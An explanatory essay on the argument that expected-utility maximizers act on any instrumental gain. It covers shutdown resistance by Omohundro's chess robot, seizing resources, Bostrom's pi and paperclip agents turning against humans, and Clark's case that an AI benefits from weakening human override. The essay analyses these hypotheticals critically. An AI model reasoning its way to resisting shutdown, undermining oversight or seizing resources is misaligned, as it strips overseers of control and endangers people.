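# The argmax argument: why an expected-utility maximizer is said to act on any instrumental gain, however small

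## Expected utility, argmax and the outline of the argument

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Decision theorists mostly use the idea to work out how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. Writers on AI safety use it to predict what an advanced AI system would do. Their best-known prediction is that such a system would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its final goal (the thing it values for its own sake), because resources and survival are useful instrumental goals, or means, for achieving almost anything. In its strongest form, the prediction is that the maximizer will perform an instrumental act whenever doing so gives higher expected utility than any alternative, however small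 the difference.

### The choice rule

An outcome's utility is a number that records how strongly the agent prefers it to the alternatives. It need not measure money or pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks free and dry if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. In general, for an action *a*,

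$$EU(a) = \sum_{o \in O} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where *O* is the set of possible outcomes, $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and $U(o)$ is the utility of *o*. The choice rule is then

$$a^{*} \in \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; EU(a)$$

with *A* standing for the actions open to the agent. "Max" would name the highest value itself; "argmax" names the action, or set of actions, at which that value occurs. If several actions tie for the top, the rule permits any of them. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same definition, ties included.

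The probabilities in the formula are the agent's own degrees of belief, so a maximizer that wrongly expects a purchase to help will still make it. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that "maximizes expected utility" may mean that a system calculates the figures and picks the highest, or only that it behaves as if it did, and that the weaker reading is enough for predicting behavior.

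Utility scales are arbitrary in roughly the way temperature scales are. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice. If the walker's utilities all go up a thousandfold, the comparison becomes 5,000 against 4,000 and the walker still takes the umbrella. But the relative spacing of the utilities does matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the example with utilities of 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free and dry. The order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it behind.

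The margin of an act is its expected utility, after all costs and risks, minus that of the best rival. It has no absolute size, because a margin of 0.0006 on one scale is 600 on another, and both scales describe the same agent. A margin can still be small relative to something else, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes, since changing the scale doesn't change that ratio. But the argmax rule depends only on the order of the expected utilities, so a maximizer can't treat even a tiny margin as negligible. A designer who wanted an agent to disregard gains below some fraction of the gap would have to give it a different rule.

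### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a single task, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected utility is then its probability of success. It can do the task directly, or it can first get an extra server. The server would help a little, but getting it takes time and might go wrong, both of which lower the chance of success.

| | Do the task directly | Get the server first | What the maximizer does |
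|---|---|---|---|
| Before the server's costs | 0.9000 | 0.9010 | (not yet the real comparison) |
| After the server's costs | 0.9000 | 0.9006 | Gets the server |
| With a further cost of 0.001 | 0.9000 | 0.8996 | Does the task directly |

The server raises expected utility by 0.001, the gross gain, and getting it lowers expected utility by 0.0004, which leaves a margin of 0.0006. Most people would not bother with a server for six more successes in ten thousand attempts. The maximizer gets it every time it faces this choice, because the rule always picks the option with the higher expected utility, however small the margin.

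A tiny loss can also change the agent's choice, so insensitivity to size does not bias it toward acquisition. If getting the server lowered expected utility by a further 0.001, perhaps because of a slightly longer wait, the margin would become −0.0004 and the agent would never get the server. People who cite the argument tend to dwell on tiny gains and overlook the effect of tiny losses.

An agent will also accept only a small risk for a small gain. Suppose the server, at 0.9006, also carried a probability *p* of ruining the task. The agent would still choose it only if (1 − *p*) × 0.9006 exceeded 0.9, which requires *p* to be below about 0.00067, or one chance in 1,500. Tarsney makes the general point that a maximizer will run some risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position that it strictly prefers, provided the risk is small enough. When the gain is an epsilon gain, meaning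 positive but arbitrarily small, the acceptable risk may be very small indeed.

"Every time" also assumes that the agent's estimates are precise. An agent whose estimates vary by a percentage point from one occasion to the next will sometimes get the server and sometimes not, because the noise is much larger than the difference of 0.0006. People who state the argument often restrict it to "sufficiently powerful" agents without specifying which ability they mean. The relevant ability here is accurate estimation, not access to servers or the strength to resist an operator.

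### The argument in steps

With the rule in place, the argument is short.

1. The agent takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility.
2. The instrumental act is available to the agent.
3. After all costs and risks, the instrumental act has a higher expected utility than every other available action.
4. Therefore the agent performs the instrumental act.

The argument is valid. If the act has higher expected utility than every alternative, it is the only member of the argmax set, so an agent that always chooses from that set must choose it, however small the margin. Anyone who rejects the conclusion for a particular system has to say which premise is false of that system.

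Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will follow argmax. The usual argument that they will is that an agent whose choices do not fit expected-utility theory can be exploited through a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. Competent systems will avoid this, the argument goes, and so will behave as maximizers. Bales argues that this fails as it stands. The mathematical result behind it needs four conditions on preference, and nobody has produced a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates one of them, continuity. (Continuity requires, roughly, that a large enough chance of something better can make up for a small enough chance of something worse.) The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome, however improbable, which is odd but not a sure loss. Tarsney is also skeptical of the exploitation arguments,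 but adopts maximization anyway because it is the standard assumption in the field.

The rule has critics even as an account of how one ought to choose. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. This debate bears only indirectly on the prediction, because a given machine might not follow the rule even if the rule is a sound norm of rational choice.

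Availability covers both what the agent can do and what it has worked out. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that a system will not see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it would achieve more of its goals with more resources. (Reinforcement could also give a system the habit of acquiring computing power without that understanding.) "Sufficiently powerful" here means able to recognize the option and carry it out.

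The main difficulty is the requirement that the act beat every alternative, not only doing nothing. In Arbital's example, someone who wants to get to San Francisco does better by paying one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket than by staying at home, but this is still a bad plan if another seller charges $400. In the server case, suppose the system could rent a few hours on somebody else's machine, for an expected utility of 0.9007 after costs. Buying the server still beats doing the task directly by the same margin as before, but the maximizer no longer buys it because renting has a higher expected utility.

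The rental is also a way of acquiring resources, so the breadth of the description matters. "Acquire resources" covers a very large set of plans, and for many goals it is hard to believe that the best plan lies outside that set. Arbital's example of a narrow strategy, "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", would have to be better than far more alternatives. We can therefore have good reason to predict that a maximizer will acquire resources in some way without having good reason to predict any particular way.

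Arbital also states a condition under which even the smallest gains count. A goal will call for using every joule of energy if, for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. (Taken literally, this would leave no best plan, so it has to apply only to plans that leave some energy unused.) An agent that wants a button to stay pressed could satisfy the condition by using the energy of one more star to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. The improvement can be small, but the plan with the extra joule must be better overall, after accounting for whatever it takes to get the joule. Whether it is better depends on facts about the world that do not follow from the choice rule.

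### From a reason to an act

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the general thesis behind these predictions. The thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. Bostrom was reworking Steve Omohundro's earlier proposal that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless something explicitly counteracted them.

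Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits that definition into the two claims linked by the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue those things. He disputes that the first implies the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

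Philosophers call a consideration like the usefulness of the money a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts in favor of an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental pressure*, draws nearly the same distinction with numbers. Suppose an AI system values each paperclip at 1 and could turn a human being into 1,000 paperclips, but its utility function also includes a penalty of 1,000,000 for killing a human. The net value of the act is −999,000, so a maximizer with any harmless alternative would not do it. The value of the paperclips still counts in the sum, and it could decide a different comparison. If the system found a way to get even 900 paperclips out of a human without killing anyone, the gain would remain and the penalty would not apply.

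Proponents get from having a reason to acting on it by including every consideration in the act's expected utility. Anything the agent cares about that counts against the act, such as the resources it uses, its danger or a scruple, lowers that total, so no consideration is left outside it to outweigh a positive margin. The margin therefore reflects the balance of all the agent's reasons, and a maximizer acts on it.

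Robbing the bank has a large gross gain but a negative margin, which means another act has higher expected utility, so the example doesn't contradict the numbered argument. An agent that refused the act with the highest expected utility because of scruples outside its utility function would not be a maximizer. Tarsney allows for agents of that kind, with an aversion to seeking power as such, and grants that no prediction about a particular agent could be certain if such aversions might be arbitrarily strong.

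But the repair makes the argument harder to support with Bostrom's thesis. The first half of the thesis is about gross gains (having the resources would help), while the numbered argument needs a positive margin. The thesis is also about most goals and many agents, whereas a choice belongs to one agent with one utility function. In Arbital's example, someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even though most of the other utility functions that person might have had would favor doing so.

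Bostrom moves from the gross gain to the margin by arguing that acquiring resources could take very little effort. A civilization or machine with mature technology could launch one self-replicating probe and let it and its copies gather resources across space, so further expansion would be worthwhile even if each addition brought only a marginal benefit. He says explicitly that this depends on circumstances. For agents without that technology, or with competitors of similar strength, the effort of acquiring more may outweigh the benefit. Here, "sufficiently powerful" means able to get resources with little effort and without effective opposition. An agent could lack that ability even if it estimated every probability perfectly.

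## The chess robot that resists being switched off

Steve Omohundro's original argument uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented the argument at a conference in September 2007 and published it the following year. He chose chess because it is simple and seems harmless. He concluded that unless its designers took great care, the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

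### What the robot stands to lose

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, suggests that a chess program's utility function could be the total number of games it wins in a given future. If someone unplugs the program, it wins no more games. Omohundro infers that an outcome in which an agent "dies" has the lowest possible utility for it, and that the agent "will do almost anything it can" to avoid such outcomes.

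To check that inference with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it before it plays any of them. If it leaves the plug unguarded, its expected utility is 900. Guarding the plug would remove the danger but use up time in which the robot would have won ten games, so its expected utility would be 990. The gross gain is 100 wins and the margin over leaving the plug unguarded is 90, so the robot guards the plug even though nobody gave it a goal involving the plug.

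Now suppose the chance of unplugging is only one in 200. The robot can expect 995 wins if it does nothing and still 990 if it guards the plug, so it leaves the plug alone. Being unplugged still means no wins, the "lowest possible" result, but the robot won't do "almost anything" to prevent it. How much it will give up to protect itself depends on how likely unplugging is as well as how bad it would be. With these numbers, it guards the plug only when the risk is above 1%.

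The robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) also has a motive to break into computers and rob banks, because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. If it believes that its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it has a motive to kill the owner. Its utility function gives murder no negative weight, so the robot resembles Yudkowsky's paperclip maker without the million-point penalty for killing.

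The robot's motives to acquire resources and to avoid being unplugged can conflict, because robbing banks gives people a good reason to unplug it. If stolen hardware would add five wins but raise the chance of unplugging by one percentage point, and that increase would lose about ten wins on average, the theft is a mistake by the robot's own standard. Omohundro's robot therefore behaves like a sociopath only if it can usually do so without being unplugged.

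Real chess programs don't resist being switched off, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that more computing power would not change this. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. The program compares legal moves, which don't include guarding its plug, so a faster computer would only let it search further through the same game.

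That seems right about ordinary chess programs. It contradicts the second premise of the numbered argument, that the instrumental act is among the available actions. But Omohundro has in mind a machine that can predict how its actions will affect the world, including itself. Here "sufficiently powerful" means able to represent the plug, the owner and its own future, and to choose among actions that affect them. Skill at chess is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

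### The price of disobeying a drive

Omohundro calls self-protection and resource acquisition "drives", which *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the conference talk, he explains this in economic terms. An agent whose top-level goals contradict a drive does not have to follow it, but gives something up by not doing so. Agents will follow the drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to."

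Suppose the robot's designers had also made it value its owner's control over the plug as much as 95 wins. In the version with a 10% risk, it would then leave the plug unguarded and give up 90 expected wins. A drive in this sense is a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, so an agent can have a drive and never act on it, even though it gives something up by not doing so.

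To predict an action, we also need the choice rule. Omohundro states it in the talk and recommends it for predicting what a rational agent will do, but his shorter versions of the argument omit it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that if your goal is good chess, and being turned off means no chess, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." He argues the same way for getting resources, copying yourself, improving your algorithms and resisting changes to your goal. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the logic, but that very smart people keep arguing against it.

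Part of the explanation may be that "should" has two readings. It can mean only that there is some reason to act, which other reasons may outweigh, and on that reading the nephew is right. It can also mean that the act is best all things considered, but the one-sentence versions leave out the probabilities, drawbacks and alternatives needed to judge that. Omohundro makes an exception for "perverse" goals such as turning yourself off, but the robot facing a one-in-200 risk has an ordinary goal and still does not guard its plug.

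Designers could try to counteract a drive explicitly, but Omohundro thinks this is harder than it sounds. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, considers a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own source code. The system might build a separate agent to run the improved computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. The revulsion lowers the utility of one way of improving but doesn't reduce the benefit of improvement itself, so a maximizer will look for another way to get it.

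But every detour has drawbacks, so a small benefit will not justify many of them. Omohundro seems to accept this. In the 2008 paper, which appeared in Polish translation as Omohundro (2024), he writes that a system would make every effort to overcome barriers to self-improvement if the potential gain were large enough. This is more cautious than the claim that a maximizer will act on any gain, and I expect it to hold for many systems that do not follow argmax exactly.

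### The digits of pi

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* gives a much clearer example of the choice rule, a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Sharadin quotes the passage at length in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The superintelligence might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation was the best way to get more digits. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn."

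The word "instantly" reflects argmax. As the agent's expectations shift, the expected advantage of attacking goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, and the agent's choice switches completely when that advantage crosses zero. Bostrom does not require the advantage to be large, and an expected gain of one digit would be enough.

As with the server, such a small gain would justify only a tiny risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent expects 10³⁰ digits from cooperating, one more if it attacks and wins, and none if it attacks and loses. It will attack only if its chance of losing is below about one in 10³⁰. If victory would instead double the number of digits, it will attack whenever it is more likely to win than lose. The case with the large gain is more worrying in practice, and it does not depend on the agent acting on any gain, however small.

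Bostrom qualifies the passage by allowing that people might set up a situation in which the agent's best way to get digits is to promote human welfare or behave morally. He warns that the agent's good conduct would then last only as long as the situation did.

### Would a self-improving system become a maximizer?

So far the robot has followed argmax by assumption. Omohundro also argues that real systems would come to follow it, whatever their original design. In his 2008 talk he claims that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" will converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement, and he applies this to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. Here he uses "sufficiently powerful" in a different sense, to mean able to understand and modify itself.

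The argument begins with self-modification. An improvement to a system's algorithms helps it in everything it does afterward, so a system with goals has a strong reason to look for such improvements. One kind of improvement is removing what Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up the system's resources with no benefit from its own perspective.

Omohundro's simplest example of a vulnerability is a circular preference. An agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it will pay to travel to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, ending where it began after having paid for three trips. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump because an adversary who sold the tickets could keep it going until the agent ran out of money. Inconsistent probabilities create a similar vulnerability. A bookmaker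 can offer the agent a set of roulette bets, each of which it willingly accepts, that together lose it money whatever the result of the spin.

Competition and evolution also remove vulnerabilities, but only those that come up. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had not lived around shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this vulnerability. A self-improving system, by contrast, could look for weaknesses before anyone exploited them. According to the theorem Omohundro relies on, an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

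It is not obvious how this process would start, because an agent with circular preferences sees every trip as an improvement and has no clear standard by which to judge the whole circuit a waste. Omohundro answers in the 2008 paper that an irrational system may have parts that evaluate consequences in a roughly rational way, and that these parts will try to extend their rationality to the rest. Self-modification would then mostly move the system toward greater rationality. This is plausible for a system with such parts, but it means the process starts from a system that is already a partial maximizer.

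Omohundro also says in the talk that a system will have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a condition that matters a good deal for very small gains. In the paper, Omohundro concedes that full rationality will usually take too much computation, and expects real systems to approximate it by spending their computation where it matters most. Almost by definition, computation matters least when the margin is tiny. If finding a mistake that loses one game would take five games' worth of computing time, a sensible robot will leave the mistake alone. So the process that is supposed to produce maximizers gives us little reason to expect them to get the smallest comparisons right.

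Philosophers have focused on whether the theorem applies at all. Besides the missing money pump for continuity, Bales reports Elliott Thornley's 2023 argument that no money pump for completeness succeeds either when the subject is AI rather than human rationality. Completeness requires that, given any two prospects, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose a robot that plays both chess and checkers has no preference between ten chess wins and ten checkers wins, and still has none when the chess side is raised to eleven. If it had been indifferent between the original options, it would now prefer the side with the extra win, so its preferences are incomplete. The robot could swap eleven chess wins for ten checkers wins, and then swap those for ten chess wins, losing a win and gaining nothing. But its preferences do not require either swap. It could adopt a policy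 of never accepting anything worse than an option it had already given up, which would forbid the second swap. The robot would then avoid the loss without acquiring complete preferences.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness nevertheless succeeds for his purposes. He wants to know whether a system's behavior can be modeled as maximizing expected utility, while Thornley, as Bales reads him, asks whether the system will actually decide that way. Bales doesn't develop the point, but it might rest on his treating a preference as a disposition to choose. Once the robot has given up eleven chess wins for ten at checkers, its policy makes it refuse ten chess wins, just as it would if it preferred the checkers. An observer might therefore find a utility function that fits its behavior from then on. But that function would depend on which swaps the robot had happened to make, so it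 would be of limited use in predicting the robot's behavior before it made them.

A related worry is that the theorem tells us little even where it applies. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's thesis, observes that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, possibly a very complicated one. A robot that lets its owner unplug it maximizes a function that gives a high value to letting the owner unplug it. To predict that the robot will resist, we must also assume that its utility depends on something like future wins. *AI prediction case study 5* finds it plausible that most agents would be driven toward extra power and resources, but calls it "plausible but unproven" that a realistic agent would pursue them dangerously. Bales similarly suggests that knowing what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than having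 a formal model of how it decides.

### Reasons that may be very weak

Even if we grant the goal and the choice rule, the convergence thesis also requires that acquiring resources helps with the goal. The philosopher Sharadin thinks people have accepted this claim too quickly. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows. There is an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. So almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources. The argument is valid, and Sharadin accepts the first premise, but whether the second is true depends on what it means to "promote" a goal.

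A natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this needs a baseline for comparison. One proposal compares the act with doing nothing. Sharadin replies with the case of Artie, a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing cannot be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so the proposal implies that doing nothing does not promote Artie's getting the job, even though it is the only way he can get it.

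Another proposal compares the chance of success just after the act with the chance just before. Suppose that Artie, now employed, will probably publish regularly, might publish only sporadically, and is very unlikely to publish nothing. His chances of tenure would be 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively. Sharadin weights each chance by how likely Artie is to choose that course and gets an initial probability of about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower this to 75%, so under this proposal it would count as working against his goal, even though it is far better for his prospects than publishing nothing.

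Sharadin's solution is to make promotion a comparison between two acts. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes tenure, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. It follows that "acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal" is strictly incomplete, because it does not say what the alternative is. Sharadin argues that once we take the comparative view, the case for the premise falls apart. (The paper also considers accounts on which promotion is a matter of fit, and reaches the same verdict.)

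The comparative view requires no change to the numbered argument, which already compares the instrumental act with every alternative, as in the earlier example of buying a server when renting was better. It does weaken the general thesis that was supposed to support the argument. The fact that resources are useful for almost anything often shows only that getting them is better than doing nothing, not that it is an agent's best option.

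Sharadin adds in a footnote that even if these reasons exist, they will usually be extremely weak. This paper sets the question of weight aside, and a companion paper argues that the reasons may be as weak as a reason can be. A human would probably not act on reasons that weak, because other motives would outweigh them. Laziness alone would be enough to outweigh a very weak reason to rob a bank, and so would conscience.

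An agent that follows argmax takes the best option however small its margin over the alternatives, but almost any drawback will cancel a small gross gain. Whether the agent acts on a weak reason therefore depends on how many things it cares about that could count against the act. A person cares about hundreds of such things. The chess robot cares only about chess, so a weak reason to take some hardware can be defeated only by lost playing time, the risk of being unplugged and other threats to its winning record. Those could be enough where people guard their hardware, but the same weak reason would be much more dangerous where nobody does.

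### The veto as a cost

Recent work has sought a stronger argument for shutdown resistance than a generalization about most goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the human power to override an AI system as a hindrance to the system's goal. He is responding in part to the philosopher Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly selected desires was no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that his result does not involve a distribution over goals. If an agent must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, an early shutdown reduces how much of that goal it achieves.

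A simplified version of the reasoning fits on one line. Let *X* be the robot's expected wins if nobody intervenes, *q* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the expected number of wins lost in that case. Then

$$EU = X - qL$$

and whenever *L* is positive, a lower *q* means a higher expected utility. With the robot's original figures this is 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 900. We could replace wins with digits of pi and the sign would stay the same. That is a real advantage over arguments about randomly chosen goals. But the sign comes almost entirely from the assumption that *L* is positive, so we need to look at what justifies it.

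Clark is unusually explicit about his premises. He assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence, which together make it an expected-utility maximizer. Because he assumes these conditions, his argument does not settle the dispute about money pumps. Clark points out that his argument does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, such as the one Thornley has proposed as a way of making AI systems accept shutdown.

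The agent must also hold its goal as "settled". By this Clark means that the agent believes an override would neither give it evidence about what its goal should be nor fix errors in how it pursues that goal. This is a demanding condition. Suppose the chess robot has a fault in its endgame, and its owner wants to unplug it for a repair that will make it lose 20 wins and then gain 100 extra. *L* is now −80, and a robot that understood this would let its owner unplug it. Omohundro's robot wants money for chess tutors, so it evidently thinks its play can improve, though it might prefer to arrange the lessons itself. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are, and that nobody has tested the part of the condition about competence.

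Much of the paper is about AI systems with benevolent goals. A system that correctly values human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but Clark argues that it could still gain by making people less likely to use their override, which need not harm anyone. Even if it did harm the few people who hold the override, the loss would be small under a goal that adds up welfare across the whole population. His stronger results here require further conditions, including that a certain ratio equals one, which he acknowledges is an assumption not based on evidence.

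Clark's conclusion that a weaker veto is better for the goal also concerns the gross gain, since he holds everything else fixed. He concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If no way of weakening the veto is worth its drawbacks, the agent has only what he calls a regret. If some way is worth them, the agent will compare the drawbacks of its options, which include compliance and making itself indispensable as well as removing the people who hold the veto.

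The chess robot has such an option too. Guarding the plug was worth 990 expected wins, against 900 for doing nothing. Suppose that being pleasant to its owner would lose the robot one win and cut the risk of unplugging from 10% to 0.5%. This is worth 999 × 0.995, or about 994 expected wins, so the robot is pleasant to its owner and leaves the plug unguarded, for as long as that yields more expected wins than guarding it.

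## One million paperclips and the full cauldron

The chess robot and the machine that calculates pi can never complete their goals. There is always another game to win or digit to find, so more resources are always of some use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that giving an agent a goal it can finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips, would not remove the motive to acquire resources, because the agent could never be certain that it had finished.

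### What a finished job leaves to gain

The philosopher John Danaher quotes Bostrom's central passage on the over-verification problem in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The agent has only uncertain perceptual evidence that a million paperclips exist, so a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. It might have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips might be false. Bostrom says it should therefore go on making paperclips to reduce the chance that it is still short, even if that chance is astronomically small. He also imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed.

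Extra paperclips help only if the goal is *at least* a million. If the goal is exactly a million, one too many misses it, and the agent can only recount and correct the number. The reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, uses a goal of ten paperclips and still concludes that trying to become more certain is always more valuable than stopping.

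This agent doesn't value certainty itself, because its utility depends on how many paperclips there are, and counting doesn't change that. A recount raises expected utility only because the agent could fix a mistake if it found one. The gross gain from checking is therefore the probability of a mistake multiplied by the probability that the agent would find and fix it.

As an invented example, suppose the utility is 1 for exactly a million paperclips and 0 for any other number. The chance of a miscount is one in a million. Checking again, and correcting any error found, would cut it to one in ten million.

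| | Chance of exactly one million | Margin over stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.9999990 | |
| Check, at no risk | 0.9999999 | +0.0000009 |
| Check, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining the result | 0.9999899 | −0.0000091 |

If the check is free of risk, the maximizer carries it out for a gain of nine in ten million. If the check requires seizing somebody's data center, and the seizure has a one in 100,000 chance of ruining the result, the expected loss exceeds the gain and the agent stops. The seizure beats stopping only if that risk is below about one in 1.1 million.

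Bostrom's premise that some doubt always remains also means that the agent can't rule out that its next check will do damage. The data center's owners might fight back and wreck the factory, or a paperclip might fall down a drain during the recount. So doubt about the count doesn't by itself determine whether the agent will continue. That also depends on whether another check is more likely to repair the result than to ruin it.

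Repeated checking also has diminishing returns. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the second is worth 0.00000009 and the third a tenth of that. If each check carried a one-in-a-trillion risk, the agent would stop after the sixth. Real checks would probably remove less doubt, because a second count with the same camera repeats the camera's mistakes, and an agent that doubts its own memory has to remember the result of the new check too.

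However many checks the agent runs, and whatever technology it uses, they can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, because that is the remaining chance of failure. The machine calculating pi has no such limit, since enough extra digits could justify a large risk. A goal that can be fully achieved therefore limits the risk worth taking once the job is apparently done, though further checking still offers some gain.

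Instead of stopping or seizing the data center, the agent could also recount the paperclips with the equipment it already has. If three safe recounts reduced the doubt to one in a billion, seizing the data center could then add at most one in a billion to the chance of success, against a risk 10,000 times as large. Safe checks reduce the benefit of dangerous ones, so an agent with many safe checks available is unlikely to seize the data center.

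Danaher is unsure what to make of Bostrom's argument. He notes that it involves many far-fetched possibilities and says it is hard to settle what standard of possibility to apply to an advanced AI. Whatever the standard, a maximizer has to apply it evenly, weighing a far-fetched way it may have failed against an equally far-fetched way it could cause a failure.

### Does more power tip the balance?

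People have suggested to Gallow in conversation that a superintelligence might be able to take the data center with almost no risk (*Instrumental Divergence*, 2024). They accept that humans pass up many useful things because the costs are too high, but think the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want. To assume that a superintelligence's costs are low is therefore to assume something about its desires, which we are not entitled to do if it could want anything at all.

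His reply has less force here, because we know what the agent wants. It cares only about its chance of having exactly a million paperclips, and an agent that can overpower the data center's owners runs less risk of lowering that chance. But greater ability would probably also make it better at counting. Suppose a more capable agent faces a tenth of the risk, or one in a million, but also has a tenth of the original doubt, or one in ten million. Another check would now raise its chance of success by 0.00000009. The risk is still about eleven times the gain, so the agent still stops.

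"Sufficiently powerful" therefore covers two abilities that have opposite effects on the incentive to seize resources. The power to overcome opposition makes a seizure less risky for the agent, but an agent that counts well has less to gain from one. The worrying case is an agent that is much better at taking resources than at telling whether it has finished its task.

### The broom and the cauldron

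Nate Soares used a more familiar example in a talk at Google in 2017, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with human goals. The transcript is MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps bringing water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that Mickey programmed the broom with this utility function:

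$$U_{broom} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

Yudkowsky had used the same function in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, and remarked on how harmless it looks. It doesn't require the agent to prevent every injury to every human, as Isaac Asimov's fictional law for robots does. It is also bounded. Soares points out that the broom doesn't get a point for each pail of water, which would give it an obvious reason to overfill the cauldron.

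Soares finds two faults in the design. First, the function omits almost everything else Mickey cares about. Mickey's own utility function, as Soares writes it, also gives 1 for a full cauldron, but it subtracts 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000,000 for a death, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and continues with "a whole lot more". Second, the broom maximizes the *expectation* of its score. If the broom has spare resources and is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full, it will look for a way to use them to raise that probability, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

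The two faults are most harmful together. Suppose, for illustration, that one more pail would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.95%, a gain of 0.0005 before counting any harm, but would carry a 1% risk of a flood. The broom gives a flood no weight, so it fetches the pail. An agent that maximized Mickey's function just as strictly would not, because its expected loss from the flood risk would be 0.1, or 200 times the gain. It would fetch the pail only if the risk of a flood were below one in 20,000.

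Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that a system optimizing a function of only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. Very small gains are most dangerous in this situation. A flood doesn't lower the broom's utility, so the broom will cause one for a gain of 0.0005, or of one in a trillion. Nobody could be sure of having written down everything on Mickey's list.

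The broom may still have an indirect reason to avoid a flood. In the film, Mickey tries to destroy the broom. If it expected him to knock over the cauldron in the attempt, it would weigh that risk against fetching the next pail, just as the paperclip agent takes the data center's owners into account. But the broom would be holding back only because of what Mickey might do to the cauldron, so it would fetch the pail once he left the room.

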